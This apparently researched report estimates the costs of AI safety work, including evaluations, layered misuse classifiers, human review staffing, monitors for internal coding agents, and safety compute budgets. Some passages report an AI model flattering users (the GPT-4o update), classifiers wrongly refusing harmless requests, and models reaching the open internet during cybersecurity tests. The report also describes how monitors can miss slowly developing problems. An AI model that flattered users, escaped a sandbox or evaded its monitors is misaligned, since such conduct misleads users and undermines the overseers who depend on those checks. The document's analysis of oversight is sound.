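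Time was a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. In METR's account, one of the people who ran the trial proposes separate trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies run at each release. At the same price, that would cost $3.8 million a year, which several developers could share. The proposal depends on being able to tighten protections later, so it doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download. The writer also suggests that adding another model would be straightforward because most costs are fixed. That seems optimistic if the aim is to compare models, since each would need its own group of participants and this trial had too few participants for two groups.

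### Why longer tasks cost more to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR needs tasks that models sometimes fail and estimates of how long those tasks take people. Both become more expensive as models improve.

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. By then, the best models were completing most of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the task set had few very long tasks, and that many of their human completion times were guesses.

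Better estimates require people to do the tasks. Two human attempts at each of 50 one-hour tasks take 100 hours and cost $20,000 at $200 an hour. If each task takes 32 hours, the attempts take 3,200 hours and cost $640,000. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If METR lengthened the tasks at that pace and kept the number of tasks and human attempts the same, the human hours would increase roughly tenfold in a year.

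METR can save money by using fewer human attempts or estimating completion times, but the results will be somewhat less accurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed human attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The cheaper data may therefore be good enough to follow the trend, but less useful for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

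Running the models also becomes more expensive. AISI found that the amount of text an agent must process to solve a task grows with the time a person needs for it. Testers usually cap the steps, time or money an agent may use, so a model can fail only because it reached the cap. More computing time raised success rates by up to 25 percent in AISI's tests, The Decoder reported. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This matters for safety frameworks because a test with too small a budget can make a dangerous model look safe.

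METR tried a smaller kind of human study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants each spent eight hours making the same program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results. This design can show how much more useful one model is than another without a human baseline for dozens of long tasks, but it doesn't show whether either model is dangerous.

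### What automation saves and what it misses

Much of the routine work can be automated. Kapoor and colleagues built software that runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut testing time from weeks to hours. Before that, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts from the start of a run whether the agent will succeed, so testers can stop the run early. The method reduced computing costs while largely preserving the agents' scores and rankings.

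That saving is riskier in a safety test, because an agent might behave well for 50 steps and delete a customer's files on the next. A method that accurately predicts whether the agent will finish its task could still miss the deletion, so a developer would have to check the method against full runs that contain rare breaches.

AI can also write large numbers of test cases, such as the 300,000 requests that Zhang and colleagues used to find conflicts between rules. It is worse at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a concern for anyone who wants AI to grade answers against a broad statement of character. Automation will probably keep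 lowering the cost of checking for known problems, leaving people to look for unfamiliar ones.

### The release decision and the test OpenAI didn't run

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had good test results. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release it.

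OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, the company ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model, but some experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

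None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. On the assumptions in the worked example, a test with 600 conversations and five repeats would have cost about $10,000, plus the work of writing it. OpenAI completed the launch on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hasn't said what the episode cost, but engineers spent time on it, the company discarded an update it had paid to train, and users were exposed to advice that OpenAI considered a possible risk to mental health.

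OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, but it also knew about the experts' doubts and chose to launch because of the positive results from users. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when they rest on expert judgement rather than a measurement. Acting on such a concern can cost much more than the test that raised it. The developer in the earlier example, which loses about $250 million for each month a new model is late, would lose nearly $60 million from a week's delay.

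## What does enforcement cost once a model is in use?

Once a model is in use, the cost of enforcing its rules rises with every message. At 1 billion messages a day, a check costing one cent per message would add up to $3.65 billion a year.

### From a cheap check to a closed account

Developers keep enforcement affordable by layering it. A small, fast model checks every exchange, a larger model checks only the exchanges the first one flags, and people review some of what remains. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's two automated layers for biology and self-harm. Small classifiers, tuned to miss very little, pick out content on these topics. A model called Safety Reasoner then compares that content with a detailed taxonomy to determine how ChatGPT should respond.

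The layers can differ greatly in price. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 study of why models refuse requests, introduced a lightweight classifier that could label 10,000 refusals a minute on one Nvidia H100 chip. At $3 an hour for the chip, the study put the cost of 1,000 labels at about half a cent, compared with about $10 using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Prices have changed since then, and sorting refusals is not the same job as spotting misuse, but with a 2,000-fold gap the savings could still be large.

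The choice of model also affects the cost of changing a rule. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the rule's text, so OpenAI has to retrain it when the rule changes. Safety Reasoner reads the written policy during each check, so OpenAI can revise the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, each check takes longer and uses more compute. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

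Some checks run before the user sees an answer, which delays it. Others run afterwards, which avoids the delay but means a harmful answer may reach the user before the company can intervene. OpenAI checks images and videos while its models are generating them, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background instead.

The mildest response to a breach is to refuse a request or block an answer. Anthropic can also warn the user. Its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows it to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access. For faults in the model itself, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions changing the training rewards or the standing instructions of a model already in use. Users who think the company has made a mistake may appeal, and someone then has to read the case again.

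Human reviewers also need records to read, but Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company launched a public beta of a tool that looks for misuse while keeping to those agreements.

### How much compute the checks use

Anthropic has published unusually clear figures on the cost of its constitutional classifiers, a set of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the name is a list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic used to generate training examples for the filters. It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character, which the filters don't enforce.

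The first version, from February 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. But it was expensive, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, acknowledges that the overhead and refusals limited its use. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First version | Later version |
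|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% of queries |

The hypothetical developer that spends $8 billion a year answering customers' requests would pay about $1.9 billion a year for the first version and about $80 million a year for the later one.

Anthropic first replaced its separate checks of the question and the answer with a classifier that reads both together. This cut successful attacks by more than half but increased compute by 50%. Anthropic then added a first check that uses less compute, so that the combined classifier ran only on suspicious exchanges. The last big saving came from a probe, which now screens all traffic. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports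 that the whole system uses a fortieth as much compute as the combined classifier alone.

The comparison has some weak points. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* notes that the 0.38-point rise came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 1% is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. The same filter would add more than 1% to the bill for a cheaper model. These classifiers also cover only one group of severe harms. Filters for fraud or hacking would cost extra, although they might reuse some of the same calculations.

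OpenAI's published figure is much higher. In October 2025 it wrote that the share of total compute used for safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. If the total includes the safety reasoning itself, that is an overhead of about 19% on everything else. OpenAI didn't name the launches or define the total. The company often starts a launch with stricter policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The 16% therefore shows the share of compute OpenAI was willing to use at a peak, but readers can't use it to estimate the company's annual spending.

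A newer method reduces the cost of checking by having the model assess its own conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, telling it to assess whether the conversation may be harmful. Claude replies with the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This costs little because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

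On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages are measured against the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both methods missed. Self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not, so it seems to add coverage as well as save compute. But if 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, people can't read every flagged conversation, so they need the priority score to choose which to read.

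### A worked example: 1 billion messages

The daily cost of layered enforcement is the number of messages that reach each layer, multiplied by the cost of checking one message there, and added up over all the layers:

daily cost = *n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + *n*₃*c*₃ + …

Here *n*₁ is the total number of messages, *n*₂ is the number that the first layer flags, and so on, and *c* is the cost of one check. If a layer receives *V* messages that break the rules and *H* harmless ones, and flags a share *t* of the first group and a share *f* of the second, it flags and passes on *tV* + *fH* messages.

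Suppose a developer handles 1 billion messages a day, and 10,000 of them break the rules. The first check catches 90% of those, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1 million. That makes about 1,009,000 flags, of which only 0.9% are correct. A second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, leaving 8,550 real breaches and about 10,000 false alarms. People then have about 18,550 cases to read, nearly half of them real.

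At five minutes per case, the work takes about 1,546 hours a day. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the company needs about 258 reviewers on duty. To cover seven days a week with people who work five, it would need to employ about 361, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

The table shows the estimated daily cost. The first check costs half a cent per 1,000 messages, as in the 2024 study. The second uses the prices in OpenRouter's listing for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a small policy-reading model that OpenAI released for anyone to use. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, charges $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Each of these second checks is assumed to read 3,000 tokens and write 300. Reviewers cost $40 an hour for an eight-hour day.

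| Layer | Messages | Cost per message | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light classifier | 1,000,000,000 | $0.000005 | $5,000 |
| Policy-reading model | 1,009,000 | $0.0003 | $320 |
| Human reviewers | 18,550 | $4.45 | $82,600 |
| **Total** | | | **about $88,000** |

On these assumptions, enforcement costs about $32 million a year, and reviewers account for 94% of it. Running the policy-reading model on all 1 billion messages would by itself cost about $315,000 a day.

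The compute estimate of about $2 million a year is probably much too low for a frontier developer. Even Anthropic's efficient classifiers would cost the hypothetical developer about $80 million. Real systems use larger models, process longer conversations and run more checks at once than the estimate assumes. The estimate also omits pay for the engineers who build and maintain the filters.

Small changes in the error rates can have a large effect on staffing:

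| Change to the example | Cases to review | Reviewers on duty | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18,550 | 258 | 1,450 |
| First check catches 99% of breaches | 19,405 | 270 | 595 |
| First check wrongly flags 0.2% | 28,550 | 397 | 1,450 |
| First check wrongly flags 1% | 108,550 | 1,508 | 1,450 |
| Second check keeps 0.1% of false flags | 9,550 | 133 | 1,450 |
| Second check keeps 80% of correct flags | 17,200 | 239 | 2,800 |

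Because breaches are so rare, catching more of them adds little work, and most of the cost comes from false alarms. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed breaches, but making an existing classifier less sensitive reduces false alarms and misses more breaches. Suppose a company halves the first check's false alarms this way, and the share of breaches caught falls from 90% to 80%. It then needs 175 reviewers instead of 258, but misses another 950 breaches a day. Outsiders who saw only the smaller review team could mistake this for greater efficiency.

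The accuracy assumed for the second check may also be too high. This check runs only on messages that the first check flagged, so the harmless ones among them are likely to be harder to classify than average. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 score of about 80% for the small model on ToxicChat, a set of user queries to a chatbot. The F1 score combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A model could score 80% if it caught four in five violations and one in five of its flags was false.

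Appeals also add work. If reviewers judge 95% of cases correctly, they will penalise about 8,120 real offenders and 500 innocent users each day. If a tenth of all penalised users appeal and each appeal takes 15 minutes, the company needs about 36 more reviewers. Reviewers will also wrongly clear about 430 offenders a day. Those offenders have no reason to appeal, so an appeals process corrects only wrongful penalties.

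One real case suggests how few flags people may end up reading. Anthropic had left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors and found the gap late. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), 1,197 of the exchanges were flagged and staff read 92. That is about nine flags per million exchanges, compared with 18.6 cases per million for human review in the worked example. At five minutes each, reading the 92 would have taken less than eight hours. However, contractors are probably less likely than the public to seek help with weapons, and these filters cover a narrow subject.

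### What wrongful refusals cost users

A company's accounts include its reviewers' wages but not the time users lose when a filter blocks a harmless request. At the later Anthropic rate of 0.05%, 1 billion harmless queries a day would lead to 500,000 wrongful refusals. If each wasted a minute, users would lose about 8,300 hours a day, more than five times as long as the reviewers in the example spend on cases. At the first version's rate of 0.38%, they would lose about 63,000 hours a day.

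These averages hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a general chemistry test but 26% in a harder one. A chemist could therefore struggle to use a model that almost never refuses other people. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce the problem for specialists by spending more on compute.

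Claude Fable 5's stricter safeguards made the problem more visible. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They sometimes reacted to harmless requests and switched the user to an Opus model. The 5% figure includes justified interventions and counts sessions, which can contain many messages, so it isn't a rate of wrongful refusals. It still suggests that the 0.05% figure for one set of filters on an older model is a poor guide to how often users of a newer model run into a safeguard.

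Anthropic has a reason to accept more false alarms here. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* explains that, without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same hacking abilities as Mythos, the version Anthropic restricts to approved organisations. Anthropic was working to reduce the false alarms, and it has since paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A security researcher who is wrongly refused may switch to a competitor, and the developer then also loses revenue.

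### The comparison with social media platforms

Social media companies have been reviewing flagged content for much longer than AI companies, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people do this work, broken down by official EU language. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. In November 2023, Reuters reported that early filings listed 16,974 moderators for YouTube, 6,125 for TikTok and 2,294 for X.

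Those figures are three years old, but they are far above the 361 employees in the worked example. Even X had more than six times as many people. The platforms were reporting on moderation for the EU, whereas the example covers a developer's worldwide traffic.

Much of the gap could come from the assumption that only one message in 100,000 breaks the rules. If one in 1,000 did, and the error rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 12,000 reviewers on duty. The calculation also lets any reviewer take any case, but a company that serves dozens of languages needs people who can read each one, including those that produce only a few cases a day.

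The jobs also differ. A platform decides whether to keep up a post that thousands of people may see, and it receives complaints from users, authorities and copyright holders. A chatbot conversation usually has no witness besides the user who could report it, so the developer depends more on automated detection. But the model can refuse a request before any harm is done, which a platform can't do with a video made elsewhere. Businesses that build products on a developer's model may also have their own moderators, whom the developer wouldn't count.

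So the platforms' numbers can't show that an AI developer employs too few reviewers. They are more useful as an example of what developers could disclose. If a developer published the number of reviewers it has for each language and the error rates of its filters, outsiders could do the calculation above with real figures.

### Monitoring agents inside companies

Developers also have to enforce rules on the AI agents their own staff use. These agents can change code and use internal systems, so a mistake may do damage before anyone notices it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can detect worrying behaviour and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning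 or both. OpenAI, for example, has a monitor for its internal coding agents.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measures that included how well it oversees its agents (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The oversight measures are the share of agent activity that passes through a monitor, the delay before review and the share that the system escalates. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises independent evaluators access to check such figures.

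A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that in August about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. Monitors covered all agent activity and blocked 0.002% of it, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week. Even at an hour each, those reviews would require little more than one full-time employee.

People probably see only a small part of what the monitors block. If the 0.002% refers to individual actions and staff reviewed every block, 50 reviews a week would mean the 30,000 agents took only 2.5 million actions, or about 83 each. A busy coding agent can take that many actions in a few hours. Full coverage also doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitors recognise. Park says that to verify the oversight figures, outsiders would need the detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent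 red teaming, among other things.

Monitoring an agent can use far more compute than checking a chat message. If an agent takes 200 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens to its record, reading the finished record once would cost about 1.5 cents at OpenRouter's price. A monitor that reread the whole record before every action could stop a harmful action in time, but it would process about 20 million tokens and cost about $1.50, or 100 times as much. A developer can save money by storing the monitor's earlier calculations or by showing it only the latest actions, though a monitor that sees only the latest actions might miss a problem that develops slowly.

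Asking a person to approve each action is a poor substitute. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the requests and that people stop paying close attention over time. Anthropic therefore built an automatic mode in which classifiers make these decisions.

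Anthropic later compared human review with an automated check in a trial with 1,053 paid testers. According to Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Unless sells AI products and Anthropic was testing its own software, so both had an interest in the result. The trial doesn't show that trained reviewers would do as badly, since they mostly see suspicious cases rather than a stream of routine requests. But a company that counts user approvals as a safeguard pays nothing for them, and they may catch very little.

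Monitors may need more investment just to remain as effective. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If an agent's written reasoning becomes less informative, the company may have to use a stronger monitoring model, keep more detailed records or give the agent less access.

When monitoring misses something, a company may have to search its old records. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts that identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. If each transcript contained 10,000 tokens, reading them all once at OpenRouter's price would cost about $360,000. Using a model that cost 20 times as much would raise that to about $7 million. These estimates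 exclude the cost of investigating what the search found.

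## How much compute and money do frontier developers put into safety?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. This is more useful than a general promise to invest in safety because it gives safety work as a share of a defined total. But the estimate covers only one company for about a week, and converting it into spending requires several assumptions.

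### What the 6% counts

Anthropic published the 6% figure on 17 September, in the same analysis as its measures of how well it oversees its agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company estimated AI-driven research and development at about 12% of the same compute total. The two shares may overlap, because an AI agent can do safety research.

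The 6% would normally leave out filters on customer traffic, as well as salaries, experts' fees and the cost of a late release.

Anthropic presents the numbers as a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers agree to slow down together. A single week may also be unrepresentative because safety's share probably rises while staff test a finished model and falls when a large training run starts. A series of weekly figures would show how much the share varies.

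OpenAI's peak of 16% for safety reasoning covers checks on products in use, so it isn't comparable with figures for safety research. It doesn't show whether OpenAI does more or less safety research than other developers.

### From a share to a dollar figure

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public helps convert the 6% into dollars. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan interprets the company's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reports the figure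 as $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before.

These figures allow a rough estimate:

6% of R&D compute × 73% of compute spending = 4.4% of all compute spending

4.4% × $9.9 billion = about $0.43 billion a quarter, or $1.7 billion a year

That is about 2.6% of the quarter's $17 billion revenue (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It is also roughly the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure in 2023 (You).

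The estimate counts all compute that doesn't serve paying customers as R&D, which probably overstates R&D's share. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. An employee who asks Claude to summarise a contract is using compute for neither customers nor R&D, and some chips sit idle. However, 73% is only a minimum for the share that doesn't serve paying customers.

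The estimate also assumes that one week in July is representative of three months, and that an hour on a chip costs the same whatever it is used for. TMTPost reports that the $9.9 billion includes $5 billion of short-term compute commitments, priced well above multi-year contracts. If Anthropic rented that capacity mainly to keep up with customer demand, safety accounts for a smaller share of the spending than of the chips.

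The table shows how the quarterly estimate changes with the two main inputs.

| R&D's share of compute spending | Safety is 4% of R&D | Safety is 6% of R&D | Safety is 8% of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| 60% | $240 million | $360 million | $480 million |
| 73% | $290 million | $430 million | $580 million |

Even the lowest of these amounts is far more than it costs to keep a set of rules current. For the hypothetical developer with $30 billion in revenue, revision, testing, efficient classifiers and reviewers would cost an estimated total of about $142 million a year. Scaled to Anthropic's current revenue of about $68 billion a year, the total is roughly $320 million, less than a fifth of the $1.7 billion estimated for its safety compute. The upkeep estimates leave out a lot, including most engineers' pay, so the true gap is smaller. Most of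 Anthropic's safety compute probably goes to research on making models safe rather than to maintaining its existing rules.

The amount will soon be out of date because Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI (You). If Anthropic's R&D compute grows at the same pace, the company will have to quadruple its safety compute within a year to keep safety's share at 6%.

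### What a safety chip could have done instead

When a company is short of chips, using compute for safety also means giving up other uses for it. According to Gan, Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. If at most 27% of its compute spending serves customers, about $2.7 billion of compute supported $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or more than $6 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that rate, the $0.43 billion of safety compute could have brought in about $2.8 billion.

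That is an upper limit on the loss, because the next customer in the queue is probably worth less than the average one, and customers pay for models that earlier research produced. But the possible loss helps explain why a company with plenty of cash might still ration compute for its safety teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. The cash would cover the estimated safety compute for decades at its present level. However, Anthropic already pays a premium for extra chips at short notice, and Nolan reports that it fell back to an operating loss in the third quarter.

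To give safety more compute, developers must take it from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more able. Gan considers which choice has smaller drawbacks. If developers take it from customers, service becomes slower or scarcer, but new models arrive on time. Taking it from capability research delays better models and gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability.

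In Gan's model, the pace of capability research depends on the amount of compute raised to a power between 0 and 1. The baseline power is one half, so halving the compute for capability research cuts the pace by about 29%. This gives a rough idea of what it would cost Anthropic to double its safety compute from 4.4% to 8.8% of the total:

- If capability research gave up the chips, its share would fall from 68.6% to 64.2%, and its pace by about 3%.
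- If customers gave them up, their share would fall from 27% to 22.6%, a cut of about 16%.

Gan concludes that a company with accounts like these should look to capability research first. In the baseline calculation, research becomes the cheaper source once its share passes 64%, and 73% is above that threshold even if customers could use all the research chips once development was finished. The conclusion isn't very secure for Anthropic, though, because the research share falls below 64% if internal use and idle chips make up more than nine points of the 73%. The baseline is also a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan took these inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as judgements rather than measurements.

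### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made what sounded like a much larger commitment. According to Gan's summary, the company would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The words "to date" tied OpenAI's pledge to its 2023 compute. One natural reading is that OpenAI would devote a fifth of the chips it then had under contract to this work for four years. If its compute spending tripled every year, it would grow 27-fold in three years, and that fifth would be about 0.7% of the total by mid-2026. Spending is only a proxy for chips, and OpenAI could have chosen to give more. Even so, Anthropic's 6% of current R&D compute is probably a larger share of its resources than OpenAI's pledge would now be of OpenAI's.

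In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up for the work, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never met the pledge and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Leike had direct knowledge but was leaving in a dispute, and outsiders couldn't check Fortune's sources. The matter was also hard to settle because the pledge ran until 2027 and set no amount for any single year, so a company could give a team very little in the first year and still say the rest would follow. For outsiders to check such a promise, it would need a yearly or quarterly amount, a total that grows with the company, and a definition of the work that counts.

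The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, separately committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health and curing diseases, and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. This money doesn't belong in OpenAI's safety budget, because the foundation can give it to outside groups and a grant for medical research does nothing to make ChatGPT follow its rules. If half of it went to AI resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, a large sum for outside researchers, but no one could work out from that figure how many chips OpenAI gives its own safety teams.

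### Delay as a form of spending

A developer can also give up time for safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. These sacrifices don't appear in a compute budget, but the financial cost of some can be roughly estimated.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced a release pause and a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run. It also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as ruling out most unilateral slowdowns by Anthropic, so these steps went further than investors might have expected.

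The six-week delay would put off about $785 million in revenue for Anthropic, again assuming that a new model adds 10% to revenue. That is nearly twice the estimated quarterly spending on safety compute. Revenue isn't profit, though, and the company might receive some of the money later rather than lose it.

The release pause may cost more or less than that, depending on how long Anthropic takes to improve its misuse filters. Anthropic can still sell its existing models and use new ones internally, so it loses only the extra revenue a better product would bring.

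The 14-day wait is a much smaller burden. If a new model speeds up research by 10% compared with the one before, a developer loses about a day and a half of progress by waiting two weeks to use it. Amodei has suggested that legislation should impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. On the same assumption, developers would lose six to nine days of progress per model. The loss would be far greater with a model that doubled the pace of research, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

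In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the postponed training run and estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is probably partly because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, for which it can use chips that the training run would have occupied. The estimate depends on a forecasting model and could be well off, but it suggests that the length of a delay in one training run is a poor measure of how much the company has slowed down.

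A delay also has to be used well to reduce risk. Gan distinguishes danger that builds up each month a capable model is in use from danger that comes with each increase in ability. Slowing down adds to the first and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety researchers learn something in the meantime. A six-week delay therefore reduces risk more if Anthropic spends it fixing security weaknesses than if it simply waits. The company says the delay is for security and alignment, so it would be useful to know how much compute and staff time it moved to them in those weeks.

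### Logging every chip-hour

Anthropic calculated its 6% figure from its own records, and outsiders can't yet reproduce it. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to do so in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They designed it to verify a slowdown in which developers limit the compute they use to improve their models, but the same records would also show how much compute goes to safety.

Under the scheme, each company would log all its computing work in a database, measured in GPU-hours (the use of one AI chip for one hour). Each entry would record the type of chip used, when the work ran, and who or what started it. Entries for research would also link to the code and data. Entries for an AI agent's work would link to any further jobs the agent launched, so auditors could follow a chain of automated experiments.

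The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, because an hour on a new chip can do far more than an hour on an old one. AI and human reviewers would sort the work into capability research and everything else, and staff would estimate how much compute was idle. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the result, which an outside auditor would check. Dean and Larsen give an invented example for a developer that isn't slowing down:

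| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A reader could calculate several safety shares from this table. The 4% of compute spent on safety research is 5.9% of all R&D compute, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. Adding the filters brings the safety share to 8% of all compute. In the example's slowdown, capability research gets 20% of compute and customers get 51%, so most of the chips moved out of capability research serve paying users rather than safety.

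The company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as having little effect on capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a share *p* of the compute in that category were really capability research, the chance of at least one such project appearing among 30 draws would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is about 96% if *p* is 10% and 79% if *p* is 5%. Someone would still have to recognise the misclassified project from a description written by the company.

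Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough. A company under pressure might run research on outside computers that it leaves out of its log, or label capability research as something else. Staff with a target to meet tend to choose the label that helps, even without intending fraud. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend putting the disclosures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports, because a chief executive who might be liable for an error has a good reason to pay for internal checks.

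Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 64% of compute or 20%, but it might be useless for measuring a small safety share. If the 6% means percentage points of all compute, the possible error is larger than Anthropic's estimated safety share of 4.4%. To verify a safety share, auditors would have to examine that category much more closely than the rest. This could be affordable, since safety accounts for only a small part of the compute.

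### Separating safety from capability work

Even with better records, people would still have to decide what counts as safety, and research is as hard to classify as training. For example, researchers studying how a model reasons might detect deception in one project and find a more efficient design in the next.

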